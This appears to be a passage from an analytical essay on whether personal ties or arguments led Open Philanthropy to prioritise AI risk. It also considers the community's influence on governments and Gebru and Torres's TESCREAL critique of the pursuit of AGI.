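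Karnofsky (2012) published his full criticism, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. He argued that MIRI's plan was itself dangerous, and put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's most qualified people had checked the design of a "Friendly" superintelligence. He thought MIRI had neglected a safer design, a "tool". Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, whereas an "agent" would work out the best action and carry it out. He also thought MIRI would serve its mission better with less money. Yet he called the reduction of existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy, so nobody had to persuade him that AI could be catastrophic.

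He attributes the change to what he learned about experts' views. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he says he had assumed that computer scientists ignored MIRI's worries because they knew of a strong counterargument. After moving to San Francisco, he met more people who worked in AI and came to suspect that their colleagues had not thought about the issue. Then *Superintelligence* got a better reception than he expected, Russell agreed with part of it, and reports from the Puerto Rico conference contained no strong counterargument either.

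In this account, Karnofsky changed his mind largely on evidence about what other people believed, which doesn't fit neatly under either ties or arguments. He did learn some relevant facts about machine learning, including that agents might be easier to build than tools, but he gave more weight to how experts had reacted. Because he saw no AI researcher using his tool argument, he concluded that it was probably less important than he had thought. The foundation's 2015 write-up still listed the argument as a reason for uncertainty.

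The dates mostly support his account. In June 2014, a month before *Superintelligence* came out, he recorded his guess that the neglect was unjustified. He had already skimmed the book, so its contents may have influenced that guess, but its reception can't have. Open Philanthropy's *Research Reports* page lists the write-up of the 2015 investigation under 11 August 2015, five months after the foundation named AI a priority, so the finished document didn't cause that decision. The conversations with Russell and two other senior computer scientists, Tom Mitchell and Tom Dietterich, took place between February and April 2014, so they could have contributed.

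Karnofsky later looked for critics more widely. By the time he made his case for the cause in 2016, he had asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation and spoken to 25. He met only a couple of strong sceptics, but a few prominent researchers who he thought might be sceptical declined. If two of the 25 were strong sceptics, and so were all ten he hadn't spoken to, strong sceptics would make up 34% of the 35 rather than 8% of the 25. The conversations took place after the decision to prioritise AI, so they could be used to test that decision but not to explain it.

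Accounts written afterwards can also get the order of events wrong. In 2016 Karnofsky recalled attending the 2011 Singularity Summit, but he linked to his 2010 post saying he would attend that year's summit. He may have gone to both. A year makes no difference here, but it would to someone trying to establish whether a friendship began before or after a change of mind.

One passage in the 2015 write-up suggests that the investigators had become hard to dissuade. Many AI researchers had signed an open letter after the conference, and Open Philanthropy wasn't sure whether they meant to support research on the risk of losing control of AI. If they did, it said, that was a reason to take the risk more seriously. If they didn't, they had probably not engaged with the question, which was also a reason for concern. Because Open Philanthropy drew the same conclusion from either reading, the letter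 was a weak test of that conclusion.

There is also evidence for ties. By 2016 Karnofsky shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute and by then worked for Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wrote that some of his exposure to the community's views had come through Beckstead, but that his changing social circle was a "relatively minor" factor. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, was working for GiveWell by August 2015, and the investigation recommended his replies to critics of AI risk. GiveWell may have hired him because of the change in view, or just because he knew the subject.

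Contact alone can't explain the change, because Karnofsky had known people in the community since 2007 and remained unconvinced for years. He also doesn't seem to have been especially close to MIRI when the investigation began. *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), the transcript of a meeting that month, opens with the two MIRI representatives trying to find out what he thought. But after he moved to San Francisco, his contact with the community increased just as he was meeting more AI researchers, so we can't separate the two influences by their timing.

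His treatment of MIRI is ambiguous too. In 2016 Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of five of MIRI's best papers and research results, and published its "strong reservations" about the research. A funder who only wanted to please friends had little reason to do that. But Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, citing other considerations, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a further $3.75 million over three years.

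Personal ties may have mattered more in choosing recipients than in choosing the cause. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) describes a $30 million grant that began a partnership between the two organisations and put Karnofsky on OpenAI's board. Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI at the time and also advised Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky later married Amodei's sister. Personal relationships could have affected who got the money even if arguments made AI a priority. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such relationships and removed most of its earlier disclosures, so the lack of later records doesn't show that there were no ties.

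Karnofsky also wrote in 2016 that he would now give more weight to arguments that received significant attention from the relevant people in effective altruism. When a funder reasons this way, a trusted colleague's interest in an argument becomes a reason to investigate it, which makes the influence of ties harder to separate from the influence of arguments. The public documents fit the view that Karnofsky's ties affected which arguments he heard and how seriously he took them, but they don't support the claim that ties moved him instead of arguments.

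### Did the community change government agendas?

In 2015 Open Philanthropy, the main funder, thought it would be premature to advocate regulation. The next year Karnofsky worried that people he paid to study the misuse of AI would have an incentive to attract attention, which could lead to premature rules. If the early grants helped put AI on governments' agendas, they may have done so against the funder's wishes.

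Congressional fellows and official partnerships show that people with ties to the community had access to government. Taillandier and colleagues mention a £5 million grants programme that Open Philanthropy and the British government's science department began in 2024, but it was for finding better ways to conduct research, not for AI safety. Access alone also does not show that the community influenced policy. A legislature might hold hearings on human extinction at the community's request and then pass a law about deepfakes.

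The British government announced its AI taskforce in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. The community may have persuaded ministers, but the timing is also consistent with ministers having tried the chatbot or heard warnings from scientists. The comparisons Haas recommended would help settle this, starting with what ministers were planning in October 2022.

It is also hard to tell which scientists reached their concerns independently. Russell was worried before Open Philanthropy funded his centre, but by February 2014 he was on the advisory board of a Cambridge centre on existential risk that Tallinn had co-founded. If a minister listened to Russell, the network might therefore deserve some credit. But Russell had also co-written a leading AI textbook and was capable of reaching his own conclusions.

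### Do ideologies drive the pursuit of AGI?

Gebru and Torres make a larger claim than any of these four. They argue that the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies, which they trace to Anglo-American eugenics, motivates much of the effort to build AGI.

Shared ancestry doesn't establish a cause. Modern chemists use techniques inherited from alchemists, but they aren't trying to turn lead into gold. Gebru and Torres would need to show that the people who decided to build AGI held these beliefs, that the beliefs affected their decisions, and that they would have decided differently without them. Money, scientific ambition and national rivalry could also explain the pursuit of AGI. Before effective altruism, longtermism and the rationalist community existed, the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, hoped that machines could simulate every feature of intelligence.

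Gebru and Torres's best reply is that they trace people and money as well as ideas. Tallinn, for example, gave money to MIRI and invested early in DeepMind. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. In an exchange with Karnofsky (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011), Tallinn quoted a man he described as Google's lead AGI developer telling other developers to listen to Yudkowsky. Gebru and Torres could add that they want to explain why people in AI so often treat AGI as an unquestioned goal, which doesn't require every engineer to share the ideology.

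*What just happened?* provides some support for this reply. It reports that Amodei justified making OpenAI's language models larger partly by arguing that alignment research needed more capable models. Several researchers who cared about alignment also worked on WebGPT, a model that could search the internet. One of the project's leaders presented it as a way to make AI more honest, and it was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. So safety concerns did feature in decisions that made AI more powerful.

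But the author also suspects that many of these justifications were rationalisations. People may have wanted money, prestige or the feeling of doing something important, and then found a safety argument for pursuing it. The author thinks OpenAI's early work on training language models with human feedback was much like what someone who only wanted more capable systems would have done. If that is right, the ideology was more an excuse for these decisions than their cause, which weakens Gebru and Torres's explanation.

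This history also complicates the test based on FTX, which treats ChatGPT as an outside event. If the community helped create ChatGPT, some of the growth that followed is an indirect effect of the community, and removing ChatGPT's influence would remove part of the effect that scholars wanted to measure. The size of that part depends on how soon another company would have released a similar product. *What just happened?* warns that people in AI companies found it easy to believe that someone else would have done the same work. Scholars can also choose a counterfactual that makes the community look powerful or harmless.

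### What did the descriptive studies promise?

Neither Ahmed and colleagues nor Taillandier and colleagues promised causal estimates. Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe how a community works. Taillandier and colleagues call their study an empirical complement to critiques of ideology in philanthropy, and write that effective altruists "aim to reshape whole fields of expertise". Interviews and funders' documents are good evidence of that aim, but they don't by themselves show whether anyone achieved it.

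This defence doesn't cover everything they wrote. Taillandier and colleagues add that effective altruists define what counts as a global problem, which is a causal claim if it means that other people accept the definition. Ahmed and colleagues make a causal claim when they say that talk of existential risk has spurred policymakers to turn to the community.

The defence still holds for most of their work, and causal research would be worse without that work. For example, the descriptive studies show why it would be a mistake to judge what the grants achieved by counting conference papers. Members of the community publish much of their work on forums, and a grant may pay for a reading group or a prize that never produces a paper.
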